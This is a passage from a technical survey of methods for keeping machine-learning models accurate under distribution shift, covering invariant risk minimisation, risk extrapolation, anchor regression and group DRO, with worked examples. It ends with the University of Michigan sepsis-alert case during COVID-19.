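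Peters and colleagues give conditions under which the method finds every cause, given enough data. In a linear system with Gaussian noise, it is enough for each feature to be the only target of an intervention in some environment. A single intervention can be enough if it acts on a cause that all the other causes influence.

Searching all the subsets takes a lot of computation, because 20 features have about a million subsets and 30 have about a billion. A developer can reduce the work by assuming that the outcome has only a few causes, or by first discarding features that contribute nothing to an ordinary regression. Discarding features this way weakens the guarantee from 95% to 90%.

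Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that this difficulty extends beyond a single method. They prove that deciding whether a useful invariant set exists is NP-hard, even with two environments, linear relationships and perfect knowledge of the correlations. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can settle every such case in time polynomial in the number of features.

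They also propose a compromise that minimises ordinary error plus a penalty on each feature's weight. The penalty is higher for features that make predictions vary more between environments. With no penalty, the result is ordinary regression. As the penalty increases, the result moves smoothly towards the causal rule, and under extra conditions it reaches that rule with a manageable amount of computation. They favour intermediate penalties because strict invariance can waste information. If 95% of cows stand on grass in one training environment and 70% in another, an invariant model ignores the grass, although grass would help in any target environment where more than half of the cows stand on it.

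### Invariant risk minimisation

Choosing among features makes little sense for photographs, where no single pixel causes anything. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns its own features instead. A model consists of a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. IRM looks for a representation on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Writing R^e for the expected error in environment e, the problem is to

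minimise Σ R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w minimises R^e(w∘Φ) in every training environment e.

For the usual error measures, IRM's condition means that the average outcome for a given value of the features is the same in every environment. Invariant causal prediction also requires the noise to stay the same. In the original version of the running example, X1 and the noise in Y both have variance 10 in one source and 20 in the other, so invariant causal prediction rejects all four subsets, even X1 on its own. But using X1 as the prediction of Y satisfies IRM's condition, because its weight stays the same and only its error changes.

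The constrained problem is hard to solve because each condition contains its own optimisation problem. Arjovsky and colleagues simplify it in four steps.

First, they replace the conditions with a penalty, multiplied by a number λ, that measures how far w is from optimal in each environment.

The second step is to choose the measure. Arjovsky and colleagues measure how badly w violates the equations that define a least-squares solution for that environment. This quantity changes smoothly and is zero exactly when w is optimal. The squared distance between w and the environment's best classifier is less suitable because it can grow as the representation approaches the right answer. When the representation shrinks X2 almost to nothing, the best classifier can undo this with an enormous weight on X2, which makes the distance enormous too.

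Third, they fix w. Otherwise training could drive the penalty towards zero without changing any prediction, by shrinking the representation and scaling up the classifier to match. Φ can absorb any rescaling of w, so fixing w doesn't limit the predictions the model can make. They prove that for linear models w can be the single number 1.0, in which case Φ produces the prediction directly.

Finally, they observe that the violation in the second step is, up to a constant factor, the gradient of the error with respect to w. A gradient exists for other error measures too, so the penalty also works for classification. The practical method, IRMv1, is to

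minimise Σ [ R^e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R^e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.0.

The penalty is positive if multiplying all of a model's outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the error in some environment, because the model is then not optimal there.

### The penalty in the two-feature example

Consider a predictor f = aX1 + bX2, in a source where X1 and the noise in Y both have variance s. The gradient is −2 times the average of f(Y − f), and that average is

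s(a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) − b².

The penalty vanishes only if this expression is zero in both sources, at s = 10 and s = 20. The expression is linear in s, so if it is zero at two values of s, it is zero at all of them. That requires b = 0, which leaves a = a², so a must be 0 or 1. Only two predictors therefore have zero penalty, "predict X1" and "always predict zero". The error term is lower for the first, whose errors in the two sources add up to 30, compared with 60 for the second.

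Ordinary training on the pooled data gives weights of 1/16 and 15/16. This predictor would improve in the first source if its outputs were all 1.5% smaller, and in the second if they were 0.8% larger. Because these discrepancies are tiny and the predictor's total error is only 1.9, the penalty needs a large multiplier. If the multiplier λ is below about 41, the pooled predictor scores better on the IRMv1 objective than "predict X1" does. Arjovsky and colleagues' published sample code weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

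One might hope to get the same result more simply, by giving some sources more weight than others. The algebra rules this out. The error of any predictor in a source is

s[(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²] + b²,

which is also a straight line in s. A weighted average of the two sources is thus equivalent to a single source with s somewhere between 10 and 20. The best weight on X2 in such a source is s/(s + 1), which lies between 0.91 and 0.95, and it would be zero only if s were zero.

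Training for the worst environment doesn't help either. The second environment always has the higher error here, so this method gives X2 a weight of 0.95, more than ordinary training does. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, training for the worst environment is always equivalent to minimizing some weighted average of the environments' errors. It protects against mixtures of the environments already seen, but IRM is meant to protect against environments outside that range.

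### What the linear theory guarantees

A predictor that is invariant across the training environments is not necessarily invariant elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that it is under the following assumptions. The outcome is a linear function of some stable variables plus independent noise with mean zero. The developer observes d inputs, which are linear mixtures of the stable variables and of others that may be correlated with the outcome in any way. It must be possible to recover the stable variables from the mixture. The representation keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. If there are more than

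d − r + d/r

training environments, and they differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways, then any predictor that meets the IRM condition in all of them is invariant in every environment of the family. The family includes all changes that leave the average relation between the outcome and its causes intact.

With 10 inputs, a representation that keeps one combination of them needs 20 environments, and one that keeps five combinations needs 8. With 1,000 inputs, a representation that keeps one combination needs 2,000 environments, which few developers could collect. Splitting a dataset at random doesn't add environments, because the parts have the same distribution.

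The formula can require more environments than necessary. It requires four for the two-feature example, where two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic and say that two environments often suffice in practice. They had no comparable theorem for non-linear models such as neural networks, and later authors proved that IRM can fail for such models.

Their first experiment, which stayed close to the theory, simulated ten causes and ten effects of an outcome in three training environments, with 1,000 samples from each. In some versions they added a hidden common cause or scrambled the inputs. IRM recovered the causal weights more accurately than ordinary training and invariant causal prediction in all eight versions, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training. Invariant causal prediction rarely gave weight to an effect,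 but it left out many real causes.

Even a truly invariant predictor may not have the lowest worst-case error across environments. In *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) give a condition under which it does, which also covers non-linear models. Roughly, every possible environment must have a modified version, also possible, in which the invariant features behave as before and the rest of the input adds no information. Their example is a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a plain screen. If the model may be given such pictures, a rule based on the animal's appearance has the lowest worst-case error. If every picture will show an animal in its natural habitat, the background always helps, and the rule should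 use it too.

In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) makes the much stronger claim that any algorithm with a guarantee for new environments must encode causal structure, at least implicitly. But his proof treats every feature with a stable relation to the outcome as causal, and a feature caused by the outcome can also have a stable relation to it, as in Jalaldoust and colleagues' simulation.

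### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is an image task called Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed each example in three steps:

1. They gave digits from 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits from 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. They flipped each label with a probability of 25%. Even a perfect reader of digits can then be right only 75% of the time.
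3. They coloured the digit red or green according to the final label, but swapped the colour with a probability that depended on the environment. This probability was 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

Colour alone therefore predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one training environment and 90% in the other, which is better than shape can do. In the test environment, the link between colour and label reverses, so the same rule is right only 10% of the time. The table gives percentage accuracies, with means and standard deviations over ten runs for the three trained models.

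| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

Ordinary training scored above the 85% average that colour alone allows on the training data, presumably because the network memorised some of the images, but it did far worse than guessing in the test environment. Compared with ordinary training, IRM was about 17 points less accurate on the training data and about 50 points more accurate in the test environment. IRM used only the data from the two training environments and the difference between them, without any input identifying colour as the problem.

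IRM was still six points less accurate than the greyscale model, which receives no colour information. The IRM model was also less accurate in the test environment than in training, so it relied partly on colour. The result seems sensitive to the details of training, since IRM did much worse on a similar task used by Jalaldoust and colleagues.

The experiment shows that two environments can be enough for a neural network to discard a misleading feature, which the theory did not establish. But the conditions were ideal, and hospital data rarely meet them. Arjovsky and colleagues made the misleading feature stronger than the real one, varied its strength between two clearly labelled environments, kept everything else fixed, and then reversed the feature's relationship to the label.

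### Risk extrapolation

A model that relies on colour makes more errors in one training environment than in the other. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020) built a simpler method on this observation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method, REx, trains the model to have the same error in every environment. The version they recommend, V-REx, is to

minimise Σ R^e + β · (variance of the R^e across environments).

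Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, and a very large β forces the errors to be equal across environments. Sometimes the model can equalise them only by doing worse in the environment where it was doing best.

Colored MNIST shows why a model with equal errors across training environments can keep the same error far outside its training data. The environments differ only in the probability of a swapped colour, which is 0.1 or 0.2 in training and 0.9 in testing. Because 0.9 = 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1, any fixed model's test error is eight times its error in the 0.2 environment minus seven times its error in the 0.1 environment. If the two training errors are equal, the test error is therefore the same, but any gap between them is greatly magnified in testing. A gap of half a percentage point would account for the drop in IRM's accuracy from 70.8% in training to 66.9% in testing.

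Training for the worst environment allows only positive weights on the environments, so it can't use a combination such as 8 and −7. Its test accuracy on Colored MNIST was 22.3%, while V-REx reached 68.7%, about the same as IRM. Krueger and colleagues note that some results in their comparison came from tuning on the test set, which makes a method look better than it would be in use.

In a linear system where the noise is equally large in every environment, a model whose errors are equal across environments must use the true causal weights. The proof requires three different interventions on each input.

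V-REx can favour the wrong rule when the condition on noise is not met. In the two-feature example, it penalises the causal rule "predict X1" because that rule's error is larger in the noisier source. The only linear rule with equal errors is "predict X2", which has an error of 1 in both sources but fails once X2 becomes noise. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where IRM worked but REx did poorly if the noise varied between environments.

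REx has an advantage over IRM when the mix of inputs changes at the same time as the misleading link. Krueger and colleagues altered Colored MNIST so that the training environments also had different proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour, and V-REx beat IRM in all three versions. To check that poor settings did not explain the gap, they tried 340 random combinations of settings. Under severe imbalance, IRM never did better than guessing. V-REx usually failed too, beating guessing in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials across the three versions.

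In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, published the same year, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) tried to make IRM itself easier to train. They give each environment its own classifier and average the classifiers to make predictions. They adjust the classifiers in turn, each to reduce the error in its own environment. When changing any one classifier can no longer reduce its environment's error, the average is an invariant predictor, and for many kinds of non-linear classifier the converse also holds. In their experiments, the method matched or exceeded IRM's accuracy, and its results varied much less between runs.

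### Deceptive risk minimisation

All these methods need someone to divide the data into environments, which can be difficult when conditions change gradually, like the daylight around an outdoor robot. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) presents a method that needs only the order in which the data arrived. It learns features that make the training data look as if it all came from one distribution, so that a program that detects shifts finds none.

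For each new record, the detector measures the distance between its learned features and those of the most similar other record, then ranks that distance among the distances for the records so far. If nothing has shifted, every rank is equally likely. The detector places simulated bets that some ranks will come up more often than others, and its capital tends to grow only if they do. If the alarm goes off when the capital reaches 100 times the initial stake, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. Majumdar smooths these calculations so that a network can learn from them, then trains the network to minimise its prediction error plus a multiple of the detector's capital. For classification, the detector can restrict its comparisons to records with the same label.

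He tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which the probability of a swapped colour was 0.1 for the first half of the training data, 0.4 for the second half and 0.9 for the test data. His method was about as accurate as IRM, though IRM had the advantage of being given the point where the change occurred. This version is easier than the original because colour predicts the label correctly only 75% of the time across the training set, no more often than shape does.

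In a simpler task with two numerical inputs, the misleading link weakened continuously, so there were no separate environments for IRM to use. Majumdar's main result was close to the 75% ceiling. However, when he varied the method's settings, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. A developer without test data from the target environment would have trouble choosing the right settings.

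He also trained a simulated robot arm to put a red block into a bowl, using 300 demonstrations with three combinations of table and bowl colours. With ordinary training, the arm was nearly perfect on these combinations but much worse on a new one, while with his method it kept working.

Majumdar describes three ways the method can fail. First, the training data may not vary in the way that later data does. For example, the colors of the robot's table and bowl varied only in their blue and green components during training, so the network had no examples from which to learn to ignore red. Second, the detector may be too weak to pick up a shift that matters. Third, a stable rule may exist even though no useful feature has a stable distribution.

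The two-feature example is a case of this last problem. The variance of X1 differs between the sources, so a detector would flag the causal feature even though the rule "predict X1" is invariant. Comparing only records with the same outcome is worse. For a given Y, the distribution of X1 differs between the sources but that of X2 does not, so the method would discard the cause and keep the misleading feature.

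### Where the environments come from

More recent work treats the choice of environments as part of the method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, lists what can go wrong: too few environments, labels that do not reflect the mechanism that changes, features that are stable but uninformative, and an optimisation that ends in a poor solution, which is the only one of these problems that better algorithms would address.

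Some researchers therefore build the environments they need. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRM to text classification, using training sets that deliberately differ in the strength of a misleading cue. Cheng et al. (2026) apply the idea to language models in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, which is about training one model on another's reasoning. Ordinary reasoning datasets are not divided into environments, so the researchers construct groups of problems that share the same logic. They also consider V-REx more stable in practice than IRM.

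*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) models the differences between environments directly, with a separate random term for each environment, instead of searching for features that are free of those differences.

Constructing environments requires some of the knowledge that the invariance approach was meant to do without, because to vary a misleading cue on purpose, a developer must already suspect that it is misleading. This is less than a full causal diagram requires, but a developer who can name the cue may be able to remove it directly, as with the greyscale digits. IRM and related methods are most useful when the relationship between the misleading cue and the label happens to differ across sources and nobody knows in advance which cue will fail.

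## The case for using every predictive feature

In the two-feature example, dropping X2 protects against a break in correlation that may never happen, but it raises the error in ordinary conditions from 0.91 to 10. Defenders of ordinary training think this is usually a bad tradeoff. They can accept that correlations sometimes break, but they claim that most breaks are rare or mild and that the discarded features are very useful in the meantime.

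### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, set out what causal features guarantee. Suppose the model has all the direct causes of the outcome, the mechanism that produces the outcome never changes, and a new environment may alter the features in any way at all. The causal predictor's error in the new environment is then at most

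min over f of max over Q of E_Q[loss(Y, f(X))],

where f is any predictor and Q any of the possible environments. In other words, no rule has a lower worst-case risk. But this is only a ceiling, and in a mild environment another rule may do far better. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the most accurate predictions only when the shift was strong.

Nastl and Hardt's diabetes task shows how many features a developer might have to give up to use only causal ones. Of 25 features in a health survey, they judged only four to be almost certainly causes of diabetes: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. Another six are plausibly effects of it (anti-causal features), including high blood pressure, coronary heart disease and strokes. They found that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones made predictions in new environments more accurate. This is one of several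 benchmark results said to favour ordinary training.

Some anti-causal features are safer than others, though. One of the six is health insurance, which people with diabetes have a strong reason to buy. A new law could quickly change that link, but not the effect of diabetes on the arteries.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* gives two reasons why invariant predictors often perform worse than ordinarily trained ones on realistic data. Developers usually can't tell from the source data which features are invariant, so a cautious developer may discard stable symptoms along with unstable ones. The invariant features may also predict poorly in the particular target environment.

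The causal rule can predict worse than ordinary regression even under very large shifts, if the shifts affect something other than the features. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) simulated a shift in a hidden common cause of the input and the outcome. The causal rule, which used the input's true causal effect, had a higher error than ordinary regression at every size of shift because it ignored the information the input carried about the hidden cause.

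### How often the link must break

Suppose that X2 turns into independent noise of variance 1, as in the original example, in a share p of deployments. The average error of the two-feature predictor is then

0.91(1 − p) + 19.09p = 0.91 + 18.18p,

and the average error of "predict X1" is 10 whatever p is. The two are equal when p = 9.09/18.18 = 0.5. The link therefore has to break in half of all deployments before it pays to drop X2.

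The threshold is 9.09 divided by the amount the break adds to the two-feature predictor's error, so a more severe break lowers it.

| What happens to X2 | Two-feature error after the break | Break-even share of deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of variance 1 | 19.1 | 50% |
| Noise of variance 21 | 35.6 | 26% |
| Link reverses (X2 = −Y + N) | 70.3 | 13% |
| Noise of variance 100 | 100.9 | 9% |
| Fixed at one million | 8.3 × 10¹¹ | 1 in 91 billion |

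The second row may be more realistic than the first. X2 has a variance of 21 in training, so in this case its values look perfectly normal but no longer have anything to do with Y. The last row shows the weakness of arguing from the worst case alone: if the imagined break is bad enough, almost any probability of it justifies dropping the feature. (A simple check on the range of the inputs would catch a value of one million.)

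The link between X2 and Y can also weaken without disappearing. If X2 still follows Y but the variance of its noise increases from 1 to n, the two-feature predictor's error is (10 + 100n)/121. This is lower than the causal rule's error of 10 until n reaches 12, a twelvefold increase in noise variance.

These averages suit a developer who supplies many hospitals and cares equally about each unit of error. They are less reassuring for a hospital in the broken half, where the error is 19.1. They also depend on p, which nobody knows in advance.

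A developer who is unsure about a feature can often do better by reducing its weight than by using it fully or dropping it. At the 50% threshold, using X2 fully and dropping it both give an average error of 10. The rule 0.71·X1 + 0.59·X2 has an error of 2.9 where the link holds and 11.2 where it breaks, for an average of 7.1.

### Whether broad data removes misleading links

Ordinary training may reduce the weight by itself if the data are varied enough. Suppose X2 = cY + N, where c is 1 in some training environments and −1 in others. If m is the average of c over the pooled data and v its variance, ordinary least squares gives X2 a weight of

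10m / (10m² + 20v + 1).

| Share of training data with c = 1 | Weight on X2 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0 |

The argument for broad data is that an accidental correlation in one hospital or on one website may be absent or reversed in the next, so a model trained on data from enough of them is less likely to rely on it. Developers don't have to identify the correlation or label the environments.

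The number of records does not appear in the formula, however. If the link holds throughout the data, its weight stays at 0.91 with a thousand records or a billion. If it holds in most of the data, the weight shrinks but does not disappear. Suppose every hospital in a collection takes its routine blood samples in the early morning. Adding more such hospitals will not teach a model that the hour is an unreliable clue. (Invariance methods have the same weakness, so only outside knowledge, such as a causal diagram, could identify the problem.)

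In *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, Xu, Gu and Fang (2024) prove a similar result for a simple model that learns a matrix from noise-free measurements. In each environment, the signal is the sum of a stable part and a spurious part that varies. Training on batches that mix the environments recovers the stable part plus the average of the spurious parts, so it recovers the stable part alone only if that average is zero.

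Xu and colleagues also prove that drawing each batch from a single environment and taking large training steps can remove the spurious component entirely. Each step multiplies that component by a factor that depends on the environment. If the factor is 1.6 in one environment and 0.5 in the next, the component shrinks by a fifth over the two steps, even though the average factor is above 1. The proof requires the spurious signal to vary a lot compared with its average. They suggest that this partly explains why ordinary training can sometimes do without special invariance methods. But a developer who pools and shuffles the data would lose the benefit, because each batch would then mix environments.

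Recent papers make stronger practical claims for training on more data. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2025) presents a model trained on 650,000 patient stays in the United States, Europe and China that outperformed conventional models in hospitals outside its training data. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, from the same project, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) report that four times as much data from other hospitals helps about as much as twice as much data from the hospital where the model will be used.

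Outside data are more useful when the hospitals are similar. In Londschien and colleagues' study of 400,000 patients, data from elsewhere were as useful as records from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients for five of their six main databases. For predicting two blood measurements in a Chinese children's intensive care unit, they were only as useful as records from about 100 local patients.

For images, the amount of data seems to matter more than the size of the model. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match pictures to text, using one ordinary benchmark and two with misleading cues. In CelebA, models must recognise blond hair, which is much rarer among the men in the pictures. In UrbanCars, they must tell city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object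 may mislead. On these two benchmarks, the researchers measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of class and cues where it does worst. The table gives rank correlations with performance, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Ordinary benchmark | One misleading cue | Two misleading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

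When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, the larger ones scored 2.6 points higher on the ordinary benchmark but 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars, although the UrbanCars difference varied widely. Filtering the training data also seemed to help, as models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the two averages cover different models, so part of the gap may have another cause.

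Broad pretraining leaves some shortcuts in place. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 of them from questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. For instance, an umbrella may lead a model to answer that it is raining when the picture shows sunshine. All 15 models they tested, from 2025 or earlier, scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. The researchers chose questions that were misleading, so these scores do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary use.

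Yang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on more varied data, using artificial pictures built around some of the shortcuts, and its accuracy on shortcuts not included in that training rose from 35% to 78%. But its overall performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%, which supports the main argument for keeping such features, that they help most of the time.

It is also hard to tell whether a model trained on much of the web has learned to handle new environments or has seen them before. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used image model, on a standard set of photographs and tested it on 33 other datasets. It did worse on the datasets that were less like those photographs. They also trained a copy to forget a collection of sketches, paintings and other styles. This copy averaged 45.5% accuracy on the 33 datasets, which did not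 include that collection, compared with 49.7% for a copy given similar training without the forgetting. Some of the drop may reflect general damage to the model, since accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell by about three points.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression gives up part of the prediction in return for protection against shifts up to a chosen size. It uses a variable A, called the anchor, that comes from outside the system and changes its distribution, such as the hospital or the year. The developer needs to know the anchor only for the training data. Let r = Y − Xb be the prediction error of a linear rule with weights b, and let P_A r be the part of that error that a linear regression on the anchor can predict. The method is to

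minimise E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ · E[(P_A r)²].

If the anchor is a hospital label, P_A r is the average error in each hospital, so a large γ penalises rules that predict too high in some hospitals and too low in others. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. As γ grows, the result approaches instrumental variables regression, which uses only the variation in the inputs that comes from the anchor. That limit recovers the true causal effects if the anchor influences the outcome only through the inputs.

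Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear system, this objective equals the largest expected squared error over a bounded set of shifts. A shift v adds fixed amounts to the inputs, the outcome or the hidden variables, and its effects then spread through the system. The set is

C^γ = { v : vvᵀ ≼ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ },

where M contains the anchor's direct effects on each variable, and ≼ means that the right side minus the left is positive semidefinite. Put simply, the guarantee covers shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the system during training, up to √γ times the typical size.

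In one of their examples, A is 1 or −1 at random, H is a hidden cause, X = A + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise. H and both noise terms have variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1. Anchor regression gives X a weight of 1 + 2/(2 + γ), which is 1.67 for ordinary least squares, 1.29 for γ = 5, and approaches 1 as γ grows. If a new environment replaces A with a fixed shift t, the mean squared errors are as follows.

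| Shift t | Ordinary (γ = 1) | γ = 5 | Causal (γ → ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 1 (as large as in training) | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 2.24 (the limit for γ = 5) | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 5 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 47.7 | 12.2 | 5 |

Ordinary regression is best for shifts up to about 1.5, and the causal rule is best beyond about 3.5. In between, γ = 5 does better than both. If the shift is larger than assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, but the error rises gradually and more slowly than ordinary regression's.

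Anchor regression's guarantee does not cover a shift in a direction in which the anchor never varied, or a change in a mechanism, for any γ. In the two-feature example, the sources differ in their variances, but all the averages are zero. The penalty is therefore zero for every predictor, so anchor regression reduces to ordinary least squares however large γ is and would not protect against X2 turning into noise.

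Anchor regression's gains on real data have been modest. In the bike-rental test, its errors were almost the same as those of ordinary regression. Londschien and colleagues applied it to their intensive care data, along with a version based on decision trees that has no comparable guarantee. With a well-chosen γ, the method reduced the error in predicting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, by about 1% to 3% in several unfamiliar databases. They argue that even small gains matter, since in some cases a model trained only on local data would have needed about twice as many patients to match them.

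γ is hard to choose beforehand. Londschien and colleagues left out one database at a time and picked the value that worked best on average, usually between 1 and 4. That value was reasonable for hospitals like those in training but too low for the most unusual ones, where the method could help most.

### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Where the likely failure concerns known kinds of cases, a developer can train for the kind on which the model does worst. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. For groups g with distributions P_g, it chooses the model θ that solves

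min over θ of max over g of E_{P_g}[loss(θ; X, Y)].

The guarantee covers every mixture of the groups, since a mixture's average error can't exceed the error of its worst group. During training, the program gives each group a weight, keeps raising the weights of groups with high losses, and learns more from groups with high weights.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on three tasks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Waterbirds, which they built for the purpose, contains pictures of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show a water bird against a land background. CelebA is the hair-colour task. In MultiNLI, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction. The table gives percentage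 accuracies.

| Task | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 | 93.5 | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 | 92.9 | 47.8 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.4 | 77.7 |

The break-even calculation favors prevention much more here than in the two-feature example. Suppose some of the cases in use come from the group on which the ordinarily trained model is least accurate, and the rest are distributed as in training. Group DRO then has higher average accuracy than ordinary training once these extra cases exceed about 11% of the total for Waterbirds, 5% for CelebA and 11% for MultiNLI. The thresholds are low because group DRO lowered average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

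These results depended on stopping the networks from memorising their training data. A large network can fit every training example perfectly, which brings its loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO nothing to improve. With standard settings on CelebA, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO rose to 86.7% and ordinary training fell to 37.8%.

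The developer needs to know the group of every training example, though not of the cases the model meets in use. The choice of groups determines how large a shift the method covers. Training for the worst environment failed on Colored MNIST. If the groups were combinations of label and colour instead of environments, a mixture of them could contain any proportion of swapped colours, including the 90% in the test environment, but someone would have to know that colour is the problem and record it for each image.

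There is no guarantee for a group that nobody defined, such as birds photographed against snow. Each additional cue also multiplies the number of groups. UrbanCars already has eight. In real data, some combinations may be so rare that a model has almost no examples to learn from.

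## The case for detecting shift and correcting the model in use

Every preventive method needs somebody to anticipate what might change, by drawing a selection diagram, finding environments that differ in the right way or defining groups. Advocates of detection doubt that anybody can do this well enough, and would rather respond to changes as they appear. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that a model trained to withstand some kinds of shift can still do badly under others that nobody expected.

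The list of possible changes would have to be long. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) list 14 questions for hospitals to ask about their models, on topics including scanners, software, treatments and payment rules, and note that the list isn't exhaustive. Some of the cases in their supplement would have been hard to foresee. For example, they report that recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, when the American government introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis.

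### The Michigan sepsis alerts

The letter's main example comes from the University of Michigan Hospital. The hospital used a model from Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the hospital set the model to alert staff at a score of 6.

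In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported more alerts than they could cope with. The committee that governs the hospital's clinical AI switched the alerts off. In the letter, Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee, call the alerts spurious and explain that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever could now easily come from the virus.

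Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and other hospitals. In the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case, patient numbers fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Yet alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 21%. The cancelled operations can't fully explain the higher share. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, it would have risen only to 14%.

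The remaining patients may have been sicker, in which case many of the extra alerts were correct, or the model may have mistaken COVID-19 for bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures how much each explanation contributed. They add that even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis.

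Epic declined to comment on the surge, according to Jercich's *Epic-generated sepsis alerts increased during COVID-19, study shows*. But it defended the model against a separate study of Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. In that study, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis patients while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the researchers had chosen a threshold so low that it suited only a team wanting to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that each hospital needs to do. But the threshold, 6, was within Epic's recommended range, and the hospital used it on its wards. Epic later released a rebuilt model with a new definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review.

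### Three things to look for

The nurses noticed a change in the number of alerts, which is different from noticing that the alerts were wrong. A monitoring system can check for a change in the population, a single unfamiliar input, or a rise in error, and any of these can happen without the others.

The two-feature example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, shows how much they can differ. The table is for the predictor that uses both features.

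| Change in use | Variance of its predictions | Its error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1 | 0.91 |
| Variance of X1 rises from 10 to 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.91 |
| X2 becomes unrelated noise of variance 21 | 17.4 | 35.6 |

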